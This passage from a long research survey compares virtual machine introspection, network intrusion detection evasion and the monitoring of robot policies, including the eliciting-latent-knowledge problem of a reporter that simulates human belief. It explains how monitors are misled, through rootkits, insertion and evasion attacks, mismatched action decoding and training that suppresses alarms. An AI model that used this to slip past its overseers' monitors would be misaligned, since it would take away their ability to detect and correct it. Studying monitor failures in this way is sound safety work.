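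The hypervisor still controls when the monitor runs, so it could warn an intruder and delay the inspection. Schwarz and Rossow exclude such collusion from the attacks they defend against. In *RealmEye*, Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) address it for Arm's confidential machines by putting the monitor in trusted firmware outside the guest. In one mode, the firmware sets the time of each scan, and the hypervisor can't predict which entries into the guest will include one. They tested this on a simulated processor because no commercial hardware with the Arm feature existed yet. They also know of no public equivalent for Intel's TDX.

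RealmEye found a program hidden by a rootkit called Diamorphine and identified the two hooks the rootkit had changed. Qu and colleagues conclude that their results don't depend on the guest's operating system, even if a rootkit fully controls it. This seems too strong, because Diamorphine filters what users inside the guest see but leaves the kernel's own list of programs intact, and RealmEye reads that list. RealmEye also takes field positions from the guest kernel's build, so it assumes that the running kernel still uses those fields in the same way. The two lower rows of the table concern these assumptions. The new hardware is an advance because it protects the monitor and its view of memory, but it can't guarantee that the monitor interprets that memory correctly.

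Other researchers have trusted more of the monitored system to gain speed. In *Secure and Efficient Monitoring of Confidential VMs Using Programmable Read-ahead with eBPF*, Uesugi and Kourai found that an earlier monitor of encrypted virtual machines took up to 82 times as long as ordinary introspection to follow chains of pointers, because it had to request the data piece by piece. They inject small programs into the guest's kernel to collect a whole list at once, which made monitoring three to seven times faster. They assume that the guest's kernel can be trusted, and they confine the software they monitor to a container running on top of it.

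### A reporter trained on people's answers

Learned models have a version of this problem even without an attacker. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts that it represents internally but leaves out of its ordinary output, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. To predict the footage correctly then, the predictor presumably has to represent the replacement or interference somewhere in its hidden states. A monitor able to read that representation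 could reject the plan.

To read the predictor, the developers give it a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly when people can't tell.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The "human simulator" ignores most of that picture and works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

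The training data can't distinguish the translator from the simulator. The translator calculates its answer from the predictor's internal state, and the simulator calculates what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. The developers include only examples that people can judge correctly, so both reporters match the label every time. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a test set drawn from the same situations, because both reporters would get every answer right. They differ only where people would be fooled, and the developers have no correct labels for those cases.

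Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they lead training to favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 examples out of 1,000, a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 990.

### Replies to the problem

Some replies propose collecting better data. A person could operate the vault, devise plans that would fool other people, and label the results. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who considers every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter would answer correctly throughout training and fail only when a plan exploits something that people don't understand at all.

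AI assistants could help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues still see a gap even if the assistants are honest and capable. Training a network to acquire knowledge may take far fewer resources than explaining that knowledge to people, so the predictor could stay ahead of human understanding unless developers put far more resources into the explanations than into the predictor itself. A more speculative reply is to search directly for the model of the world that would help people predict best, and have them adopt it. But that model might have no place for familiar concepts like "diamond", in which case people would not know how to use it to answer questions about them.

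In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center calls this mismatch of concepts the core difficulty, that of learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the mismatch to be as tidy as a human model built from solid objects and an AI model built from atoms. They worry more that the AI may use concepts that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

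Other replies change what training rewards and keep the data the same. Developers could penalise complexity, since a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only needs to locate a few concepts. However, the translator must become more complex as the predictor grows and the simulator does not, so the penalty would favour the simulator once the predictor was large enough.

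Penalising computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location, and a translator can reuse the result, whereas a simulator has to infer from the footage what a human would believe. The penalty fails if the human reasoning needed for the training examples is fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues say they can't rule out a clever set of examples that makes the reasoning hard enough, and they consider this objection weaker than their earlier ones.

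A third possible penalty applies to reporters that wait for late stages of the prediction. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the robber takes the diamond, without waiting for the final footage. But the predictor can sometimes calculate what people will believe before it calculates what will happen. Once a robber has disabled the camera, it is clear that nobody watching will suspect a theft, even while it is still uncertain whether the robber will go through with it. A reporter penalized for answering late might therefore learn to base its answer on the prediction that people will believe the diamond is safe.

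The Alignment Research Center also offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a simulator ignores most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations consistent with the footage. Its answers vary a great deal but contain no more information about the diamond.

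None of these counterexamples comes from an experiment. Christiano and colleagues have one side propose a training method and the other look for any plausible case in which it fails. A single such case is enough to reject the method. This is a reasonable way to look for a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear account of why the problem is hard. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from a research group that took up the problem, likewise says that developers have no sure way to recover what a model knows and they don't.

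### How well the comparison holds

The probes in the previous section are small reporters, so ELK applies to them, but to some more than others. A probe for the position of a robot's hand learns from sensor readings, which don't depend on anyone's beliefs. A probe for "safe grasp" learns from labels that people assign, perhaps by watching video, so it could learn to detect grasps that look safe from the camera's angle. A linear probe is far too simple to compute a person's beliefs itself, but it could read them out if the network already computes something similar, as a language model trained on human writing plausibly does.

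In one respect, ELK reverses the virtual machine problem. A compromised guest gives false data to a reader that knows the correct layout, whereas in ELK's vault example the data are sound and the error is in the reader. Protecting the predictor from tampering would therefore not turn a human simulator into a translator.

Hostility also matters less for a learned policy than for an operating system. The bottom row of the table requires a system to behave the same during learning and monitoring, which an operating system normally does unless someone interferes. A robot policy may fail this requirement in an unfamiliar kitchen because its hidden states have never had to represent that kitchen, and the probe's reading would then be wrong without any intent to deceive. Developers who train a policy against a monitor can also spoil the monitor's readings by accident, because training rewards any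 change that stops the alarms, including changes to how the hidden states represent the behaviour.

Policies are easier to monitor than kernels in some practical ways. The weights of a deployed network normally stay fixed, so an operator can check them against a stored hash, which covers most of what write protection does for a kernel. Inline checks also add much less overhead. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller read and adjusted the hidden states as the policy produced its actions, with roughly the overhead that OSck needed for one scan every 5 seconds. Such a monitor can block a movement before the motors carry it out, and it leaves no interval between scans in which the policy could act unobserved.

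Invariants and robust signatures both start from documented records, which a policy lacks. The closest equivalent to the crash test for kernel fields is the experiment in which Buurmeijer and colleagues pushed a hidden state along a probe's direction. It gives weaker evidence than a crash because the policy may also represent the same information elsewhere, where a monitor watching one direction would miss it.

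Cross-checks carry over best. A monitor can compare a probe's estimate of the hand's position with the joint sensors' readings and raise an alarm when they differ, much as Lycosid compared a record with a register. It has no such second source for whether a grasp is safe unless people supply one, and the probe already learned from their judgement.

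## The view that monitor and machine must read an action the same way

If a monitor and a machine interpret the same data by different rules, the monitor can approve one action while the machine carries out another, even if neither has malfunctioned and nobody has tampered with the machine. Network security researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s because their monitors watched traffic bound for computers with many different operating systems.

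### One stream of traffic, several readings

A network intrusion detection system searches the traffic on a network link for signs of an attack. The traffic arrives in packets, which the receiving computer has to check, put in order and join before a program can use them. The monitor does the same work on its own copy and has to arrive at the same result. Ptacek and Newsham called this design fundamentally flawed in *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998). The traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to show how the receiving computer will interpret it. The monitor also fails open because it only listens, meaning that traffic keeps flowing unwatched if the monitor stops working.

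"Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service: Eluding Network Intrusion Detection" describes three classes of attack. In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the computer rejects. In evasion, the computer accepts a packet that the monitor rejects. Denial of service stops the monitor from running. All four of the popular commercial systems tested were vulnerable to every class.

Some of the mismatch between monitor and machine came from unfinished software. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, accept that diligent developers could make a monitor's analysis of each protocol complete. But internet standards don't specify what to do in every rare case, so operating systems differ, and the traffic doesn't show which behaviour the receiving computer will follow. The monitor may also be unable to determine whether a packet will get there. Handley and colleagues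 conclude that even a complete monitor can't solve these problems without outside knowledge. This counts against the view that better tools can close the gap, since the missing fact is in the receiving computer and not in the data.

Raising an alarm at anything ambiguous doesn't work well either. Ordinary traffic contains a fair amount of strange but harmless material, so many of the alarms would be false. Even a correct alarm would only indicate that an attack might be under way, without identifying it.

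### The remedies and their prices

The most direct remedy is to run the monitor on the receiving computer, where it can see how that computer interpreted the packets. An administrator then has to install and maintain a monitor on every machine instead of a few at key points in the network. Running the monitor there also exposes it again to malicious software on the machine, which VMI was meant to avoid.

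A monitor can also follow every possible reading at once. For example, when someone logs in to a remote computer over the old Telnet protocol, either Backspace or Delete erases the last character, depending on the computer. The monitor can keep two versions of the typed text, and one of them will be right however long the login takes. This fails when each new packet can add another ambiguity. Twenty packets with two readings each would require over a million versions.

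Another approach is to find out in advance how each computer behaves. In 2001 Handley and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a database of this behavior for a large site, or that a monitor could use it, since it would need a model of every variant of every operating system and application. Active mapping, introduced in 2003, is narrower. It probes the computers on a network and records how each one handles ambiguities in TCP/IP, the basic internet protocols. The monitor then looks up the right profile when traffic is ambiguous. Tests on about 6,700 real computers found wide variation, so the profiles were needed. The method does not alter the traffic and adds little overhead while the monitor is running, but a profile presumably goes out of date when somebody updates the computer it describes.

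Handley and colleagues preferred to change the traffic. Their normalizer sits in the traffic's path and rewrites it so that only one reading remains, regardless of which reading the receiving computer would have chosen. For instance, if two copies of the same data differ, the normalizer can drop one, which does no further harm because the connection was already faulty. They went through the protocols' headers field by field and found more than 70 such corrections.

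Legal traffic can also be ambiguous, and rewriting it changes what it does. One correction breaks traceroute, a common tool for finding the route packets take, because the normalizer overwrites a field that traceroute relies on. Others slow connections down. Handley and colleagues leave each site to decide how much disruption to accept, but they warn that people tend to underrate the long-term value of leaving protocols intact.

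The normalizer also needs memory to track unfinished connections. If it restarts, it loses that record and has no information about how existing connections began. An earlier design cut such connections off. Keeping them disrupts users less, but a patient attacker could hold a connection open until the next restart. An attacker could also try to fill the normalizer's memory. Because traffic passes through the normalizer, it can fail closed by dropping stalled connections or stopping traffic altogether, but an attacker might exploit this to cut off legitimate users.

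Even then, some ambiguities remain. *Incompleteness of Normalization* (Paxson, 2001), a section of the paper that appeared separately online, gives an example in which the same packets deliver either "robot" or "root", depending on a setting in the receiving application. Either reading may be valid, so the normalizer can't correct the packets without knowing the setting. Paxson thought this case didn't matter in practice, because every protocol he knew of kept the setting fixed for a whole connection and the monitor could follow both readings.

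Security researchers now call this kind of disagreement a parser differential (a parser is the part of a program that interprets incoming data). They have also found parser differentials outside network monitoring, such as between the authorities that issue web certificates and the browsers that check them. Juan, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) made the network version easier to test. Their prototype, idsprobe, takes a recording of network traffic and produces variants with different ambiguities. It then feeds the variants to a monitor, either from a file or over a real network, to test how well the monitor handles the ambiguities.

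### How a token becomes a distance

A monitor can be wrong about how far a robot's hand will move if it decodes the policy's actions differently from the system that drives the motors. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides each dimension of an action into 256 equal bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. RT-2 used the full range from minimum to maximum, which a few extreme movements can stretch, making every bin coarser. The language model inside OpenVLA had only 100 spare tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary. A monitor with the original vocabulary would therefore decode the robot's movements as rarely used pieces of text.

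To turn a bin number *b*, counted from 0, back into a movement, a decoder takes the centre of the bin:

movement = low + (*b* + 0.5) / 256 × (high − low)

Here low and high are the two ends of the range. The token supplies only *b*. Suppose a policy outputs bin 200. If the range runs from −2 to 2 centimetres, the hand moves about 1.1 centimetres. If it runs from −10 to 10, the hand moves about 5.7 centimetres. If the policy uses the wide range and the monitor uses the narrow one, the monitor would calculate a movement of 1.1 centimetres instead of 5.7, and would let it through under a rule that forbids steps of more than 3 centimetres. With the ranges swapped, it would stop a harmless movement.

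Each range belongs to a particular dataset, so somebody has to select the right one. In the sample code published with OpenVLA, the user names the dataset whose statistics should scale the output. Newer code still works in roughly this way. openpi, the code for π0, stores statistics for different robots alongside the model and loads them by name. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training VLAs, keeps them in a separate file next to the data. It can also use a different scale for each position in an action chunk, so that the same number means different distances at the start and end of the chunk. *FAN* (2026) observes that developers generally treat these statistics as fixed information about a dataset.

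*Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) lists two common alternatives to scaling by percentiles: scaling by the minimum and maximum, or by the mean and standard deviation.

A wrong range can even reverse a movement. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two real datasets. In BridgeData V2, the range for vertical movement isn't centred on zero, so a small upward movement falls in the lower half of the range. In a dataset from a different robot arm, the range is centred on zero, so the same normalized value decodes to a downward movement. This can happen in ordinary use if a policy applies a pattern learned from one dataset on a robot set up with the other's statistics.

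### Frames, gripper values and controllers

Besides the right scale, a monitor needs the point from which a movement is measured and the direction in which it is measured. Two common conventions would turn each output below into different actions. The numbers are illustrative.

| Output | One convention | Another convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five commands of 1 cm in a row | 5 cm altogether, if each counts from the previous position | 1 cm altogether, if all count from the start of the chunk |
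| 1 cm straight ahead | Away from the robot, if measured from its base | Towards the robot, if measured from a camera facing it |
| 0 for the gripper | No change, if the number is an increment | Closed, if the number is a width |
| 1.1 cm per step | 11 cm a second, at 10 commands a second | 55 cm a second, at 50 commands a second |

*One View, One Action* (2026) uses both conventions in the top row. Its policy sends step-by-step increments in the simulated LIBERO tasks, but for a real Franka arm it measures every target in a chunk from the hand's position when the chunk began. *H-VLA* (2026) expresses movements relative to an external camera, which helps one policy learn from different robots. A monitor then needs to know where the camera is, and its readings will be wrong if somebody bumps the camera.

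The gripper command is easy to misread because it often follows a different rule from the rest of the arm. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, six of the seven numbers in each action are changes from the current position, and the seventh is the gripper's width. To change nothing, a policy must output six zeros and the current width. A monitor that took seven zeros to mean "do nothing" would miss that the last zero closes the gripper.

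The controller may then apply another scale. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), a full-scale output of 1 stands for 5 centimetres of movement or half a radian (about 29 degrees) of rotation. Because a robot doesn't always carry out its commands exactly, the paper separately calculates the actual movement from successive positions of the hand.

Developers also have a reason to care about action conventions when they train policies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that mixing datasets for training requires aligned action conventions and control rates, and that adding data with incompatible conventions can make a policy worse. The same incompatibility affects a monitor after training, but the monitor has no success rate to reveal the mistake.

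### A replay with the wrong statistics

*Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) measured how much the choice of normalization statistics matters. Tai normalized the movements in recorded LIBERO demonstrations with the intended statistics, decoded the resulting numbers with statistics from a related dataset, and replayed the decoded movements from the same starting position. A developer might plausibly copy the related dataset's statistics file by mistake. Tai kept only demonstrations that succeeded when decoded correctly, so simulator trouble can't explain the failures.

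In LIBERO-Goal, all 28 demonstrations succeeded with the right statistics, but 2 succeeded with statistics from the LIBERO-Long suite. The same substitution reduced successes in LIBERO-Spatial from 26 out of 26 to none. In LIBERO-Object, each of the four substitutions reduced successes from 28 to none.

Tai also blended the right and wrong statistics for LIBERO-Goal. Of the 28 demonstrations, 17 still succeeded when the blend was a quarter of the way towards the wrong statistics, 7 succeeded at halfway, and none succeeded at three quarters. Small errors in scale matter because a grasp may leave little margin. The blending never affected the gripper values, so the failures came entirely from where the hand went and how it turned.

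A live policy might do better than this because it could use the camera to correct a hand that has gone too far. It might also do worse, by reaching positions that weren't in its training data. Tai tested neither a live policy nor a real robot, and he doesn't present the results as failure rates for deployed systems. The results do show that changing the statistics is enough to turn a successful sequence of numbers into a failed one.

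Tai put the wrong statistics on the robot's side. If the monitor had them instead, the robot would complete its task while the monitor analysed a different movement, one that would have failed 26 times out of 28 in LIBERO-Goal. This resembles the VMI attacks that change what a record's fields mean, but here copying the wrong statistics by mistake is enough to cause the mismatch.

It also makes the comparison with virtual machines less reassuring. An operator can check a network's weights against a stored hash, but that check won't detect a change to statistics stored in a separate file. Tai therefore argues that the statistics and controller conventions are part of the policy, and that anyone who reviews only the weights for safety is reviewing the wrong object.

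### Making the readings agree

Some remedies from network security have fairly close counterparts here. Tai's check is done before the robot moves, without running the policy or a simulator. It decodes a sample of normalized actions (797 frames for LIBERO-Goal) with both the intended statistics and the ones on the robot, and reports how far apart the resulting movements are. An operator could compare the monitor's statistics with the robot's in the same way.

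The size of the difference only roughly predicts its consequences. Across 336 altered replays in LIBERO-Goal, it correlated with failure at 0.47. One set of statistics shifted the movements less than another on average but led to fewer successes (5 compared with 8). Since a monitor has no good reason to use different statistics from the robot, it seems sensible to treat any difference as an error.

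The check also works only if the monitor and the machine use the same formula. Tai's formula maps an output of 0 to the 1st percentile and an output of 1 to the 99th, while Duan and colleagues describe a scale from −1 to 1. Both work, but an output of 0 is the bottom of the range on Tai's scale and the middle on the other. A monitor with the correct statistics but the wrong formula could therefore misread an action by half the range.

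A standard convention would remove the ambiguity at its source, much as a normalizer does. The simplest convention would use one range for every dataset, but that range would have to fit the largest movements. If it ran from −10 to 10 centimetres, a robot that never moved more than 2 centimetres per step would use only about a fifth of the bins, and each bin would be five times as coarse as necessary.

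Duan and colleagues propose a less demanding standard. They split each movement into a direction and a distance, and each rotation into an axis and an angle. The components of a direction always lie between −1 and 1, so they need no dataset statistics. Only the distance and the angle need a scale. They designed this representation to make training on mixed data easier, and in one set of simulated tasks it raised the success rate by 10.3 percentage points over ordinary bins. It would also help a monitor. If the monitor knew the frame but had the wrong scale, it would still misjudge how far the hand was going, but it could no longer mistake up for down. But the representation takes nine numbers per step instead of seven, and for very small movements the direction is mostly noise.

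Learned codebooks have no such standard. The meaning of an entry depends on a trained decoder, so the monitor needs that exact network as well as the statistics. Where possible, a monitor may do better to read the final commands instead of decoding entries, just as a monitor on the receiving computer doesn't have to infer how that computer reads packets.

### Agreement about the wrong movement

All of this only establishes which movement the policy has chosen. The network remedies had the same limit, since a normalizer ensures that the monitor and the receiving computer see the same message but doesn't determine whether the message is an attack.

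Gupta's simulations suggest how much this leaves out. The monitors read the commands directly, so they could not make scaling errors. ACT, the policy that controlled two arms, still failed in 19 of 50 episodes, and Gupta attributes the failures to wrong actions that looked physically valid. In another 50 episodes, clipping changed commands 4,758 times to keep them within bounds and speed limits. ACT failed in 22 of those episodes, and the difference from 19 is well within chance.

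The rate at which the commands reversed direction still predicted ACT's failures with an AUROC of 0.91, so an arm that goes back and forth is probably failing. But a policy can also move smoothly towards the wrong object. Gupta expects this from newer designs that reason about the task first and then generate the movement, and notes that no monitor limited to the actions could detect it. If someone asks for the milk and the arm fetches the soup, the monitor may read every command the same way the motors do and still miss the error.

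## The view that a monitor should judge effects instead of codes

A monitor can judge an action without decoding the policy's tokens or hidden states. It can check the commands sent to the motors, watch what the arm does, or predict what the commands will do. The policy then can't mislead the monitor by changing how it uses those tokens or states. Security researchers tried this approach on virtual machines, because a rootkit can rearrange a kernel's records but can't change how the processor works.

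### What the processor has to do

Litty (2010) named the approach architectural introspection in *Architectural Introspection and Applications*. The monitor relies only on interfaces fixed by the hardware or an outside specification, such as how the processor translates memory addresses or the format of program files. These interfaces rarely change because many other systems depend on them, whereas a kernel's developers can rearrange its records without affecting anyone else.

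Patagonix, an early system of this kind, works out which programs are running without consulting the kernel's list. Litty, Lagar-Cavilla and Lie, who describe it in *Hypervisor Support for Identifying Covertly Executing Binaries*, built it because they regarded a kernel's source code as "non-binding", meaning that nothing forces a rootkit to keep records in the format or place the source code describes. A rootkit can take a program off the kernel's list, but the program still has to run to do anything. The hypervisor therefore starts by marking all of the guest's memory as non-executable. When the guest tries to run code from a page, the processor stops it and alerts the hypervisor. Patagonix then hashes the page, looks for a match among known programs, and makes the page executable but read-only. Any later change makes the page non-executable again, so Patagonix can identify the new version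 before it runs.

In tests on Windows and Linux, Patagonix detected all nine rootkits and raised no false alarms on clean machines. It slowed most applications by less than 3%, though Windows took 30% longer to start.

Litty acknowledges that this robustness makes the monitor less flexible, since it can only observe events that the hardware registers. Patagonix doesn't detect hidden files or network connections. It also identifies programs but doesn't determine what they are for. If an attacker runs a malicious script in a legitimate interpreter, Patagonix correctly reports that the interpreter is running, but the administrator learns nothing about the script.

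A robot's body constrains its policy in a similar way. No matter how the policy encodes a grasp, the arm can't pick up a can unless the gripper receives a command to close.

### Measuring how the commands behave

The easiest effect to monitor is the pattern of the commands. Gupta compared several measures of this pattern on three policies. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy each ran 200 episodes of PushT, a simulated task in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and succeeds if the block covers at least 95% of the target. ACT ran 50 episodes of passing a cube between two simulated arms. The AUROC values for the two PushT policies come from only 100 episodes each.

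The direction reversal rate is the share of time steps and joints at which the action "changes sign". PushT commands are positions between 0 and 512 and are never negative, so Gupta presumably means the sign of the change from one command to the next. Jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. A velocity violation is a step in which the command changes by more than a set limit (30 pixels in PushT).

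| AUROC for predicting failure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Reversals worked well for all three policies, but the usefulness of jerk depended on how the policy generates its actions. VQ-BeT can jump between the entries of its codebook, so its average jerk on PushT was 2.7 times Diffusion Policy's. Diffusion Policy smooths out such jumps, and its failures involved more stalling, with 117 stalled steps in total compared with one for VQ-BeT.

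Velocity checks miss smooth failures because they compare the size of each step with a limit and ignore where the arm is going. An arm that moves smoothly to the wrong place at a normal speed therefore passes the check. This fits ACT's score of 0.52.

Gupta concludes that policies fall into two families, one with discrete codes and one with continuous outputs, and that each needs its own monitors. The data support this only loosely. On a measure of how much of the motion consists of slow waves, VQ-BeT scored 0.75 and ACT 0.74, although Gupta places them in different families, while Diffusion Policy scored 0.34. ACT also performed a different task from the other two, so some of its differences may come from the task. The study covers three of the eleven architecture types that Gupta counts, all in simulation, and the samples are small enough that the interval for ACT's reversal score runs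 from 0.79 to 0.99.

It's also unclear how early the warning would come. Each measure covers a whole episode, including whatever the arm did after it had gone wrong, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a monitor could have stopped the arm in time.

### Comparing plans and watching the video

Many policies plan a chunk of commands, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Successive chunks therefore overlap in time, and a monitor can check whether they agree. For example, if one chunk steers the robot left around an obstacle, the next should too. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called STAC that measures this agreement.

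STAC samples a batch of chunks each time, measures how far consecutive batches differ over the time steps they share, and adds up these differences during the run. It compares batches because two single chunks may differ by chance, as when a policy is equally likely to go left or right. STAC raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stayed below. This keeps false alarms to about 5% on similar successful runs but doesn't guarantee that STAC will detect any particular share of failures. STAC needs no examples of failure, and the real-robot version used only ten successful runs.

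A policy can also pursue the wrong plan consistently, or stand still. To detect these failures, Agia gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, and the time elapsed and allowed, and asks whether the robot is failing. On a box-closing task, GPT-4o judged 91% of successful runs to be successful when given video, but none when given a single image. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia accepts because a robot that is stalling or drifting rarely needs to be stopped immediately.

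In simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed to make progress, STAC alone detected 44% of failures, and the combined monitor, Sentinel, detected 93%. In ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair under a table, STAC detected eight failures and the video monitor nine. Sentinel detected all ten, with one false alarm.

These experiments date from 2024. Newer vision-language models may well do better than GPT-4o, but STAC has done worse on newer policies. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) retested it in *ReAP* and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes passed. Guessing gives 0.5. STAC scored over 0.9 on PushT in the original experiments, but in the retest it scored between 0.51 and 0.58 in three simulated settings and between 0.55 and 0.72 on three real tasks. Perhaps the newer policies persist in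 their mistakes more consistently, and STAC can't detect that kind of failure.

### Predicting what a proposed action will do

Sentinel detects failures as they happen. ReAP, a monitor proposed by Liu and colleagues, is also designed to predict them before the robot moves. Its detector computes a risk between 0 and 1 from the camera images. During training, the target risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. A predictor takes the detector's internal summary of the scene and the proposed action chunk, and estimates what that summary will be after the movement. The detector's last layer converts this estimate into a predicted risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

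ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 over four simulated settings. Its first alarm came 41% of the way through a failed run on average, counting missed failures as 100%. Some rivals were more accurate but raised alarms later. For the OpenVLA policy, FIPER, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions, scored 0.81 to ReAP's 0.77, but its average alarm time was 81% of the way through, compared with 33% for ReAP. On a real robot, ReAP scored 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates.

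The predictor does use the action, since its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when Liu and colleagues replaced each proposed chunk with one from another run of the same task. But looking ahead adds little accuracy. For OpenVLA, the detector alone scored 0.74, against 0.77 for the whole system, and for π0.5 it scored slightly higher than the whole system. The predictor mainly helps by raising alarms earlier. It moved the average alarm for OpenVLA from 45% of the run to 33%, though some of that gain probably comes from having two alarms instead of one. The predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 takes to choose an action.

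ReAP only partly avoids the semantic gap, because its predictor still takes the commands as input and learns from examples what they do. If the scale of the commands changed, its predictions would probably be wrong until it was retrained. Like a probe for harmful actions, it also needs examples of failure, which are scarce.

### Safety filters in a learned world

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given action. Its encoder compresses the camera images into a vector called the latent state, and a second part predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) used such a model to decide when to overrule a robot.

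Their example is a robot picking up an open bag of Skittles. If it yanks the bottom of the bag upwards, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, even though none have fallen out yet. A filter that waits for a visible spill is too late. They first train a classifier on safe and unsafe images to give each latent state *z* a margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative for a failure. They then calculate a safety value:

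*V*(*z*) = min { ℓ(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*z*′) }

Here *z*′ is the latent state that the model predicts after action *a*. The value is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. While the value is positive, the robot follows its ordinary policy. When the value falls to zero, a safety policy takes over and picks the action with the highest value. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

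Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would assure safety only in the robot's "representation of the world". That representation can leave out the hazard. It can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, where *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model may hallucinate.

### Hazards missing from the learned state

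Sometimes the sensors don't show the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With both an infrared camera and an ordinary one, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. It often intervened, but the fallback policy it had learned left the pan where it was.

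In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The ordinary camera could show a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model rated a spill as unlikely for over half of the action chunks that caused one. A model that also used touch-sensor data made that mistake once.

Kim and colleagues found partial remedies for both problems. For the wax, they trained a camera-only model to predict the infrared images too. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures, since the model still couldn't measure the heat. For the rice, they made the filters stricter, so that each was expected to let through only about 12% of spills. With either filter, the robot then spilled rice in 14% of the trials with a full bottle, but with an empty bottle, the filter with the touch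 sensor allowed 60% of the harmless pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Stricter filtering can make up for a missing sensor, but it also makes the robot refuse many actions it could have done safely.

An encoder can also discard a hazard that the camera shows. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a block in its way. The block was visible to the camera, but the ball's position and speed did not reveal it. The encoder is trained to make the next latent state predictable, which it can do without encoding the block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. They compared three ways for a safety filter to use examples labelled safe or unsafe, and set each filter to accept about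 2% of dangerous pushes.

| What the safety labels train | Scene pairs told apart | Dangers from the block accepted | Safe pushes refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A classifier added to a finished world model | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| The world model itself | 10% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder for safety | 86% | 3% | 16% |

All three filters met the 2% target, within sampling error, but the first still accepted 15% of the pushes that the block made dangerous. It could still meet the target because most dangers presumably came from the maze's fixed walls, which it could avoid using the ball's position. A monitor can therefore satisfy an overall guarantee even when it doesn't represent one of the hazards at all.

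With the separate encoder's filter, the ball also reached more of the reachable goals: 72%, the same as with no filter, compared with 39% and 32% for the other two filters. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, and with their best filter the ball hit the walls in 6% of episodes, compared with at most 1% for the others.

### The encoder decides which effects a monitor can predict

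In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of six encoders. They trained world models on BridgeData V2, the collection of real robot recordings, and changed only the encoder and the parts that connect it to the rest of the model. Three encoders had learned to compress images so that a decoder could rebuild the pixels. The other three, which they call semantic encoders, came from vision models that learn more general features, such as what objects are present and how they are arranged.

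To measure how well each latent space preserved the effects of actions, they trained a small network to infer the robot's action from the change in latent states. Its estimates correlated with the true actions at 0.77 to 0.83 for the semantic encoders and at 0.51 to 0.63 for the others. They also trained a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones. On the world models' predictions, it was right 79% to 82% of the time with semantic encoders and at most 74% with the others. This gap matters more than it may seem, because always choosing the more common outcome, which occurred twice as often as the other, would score about 67%.

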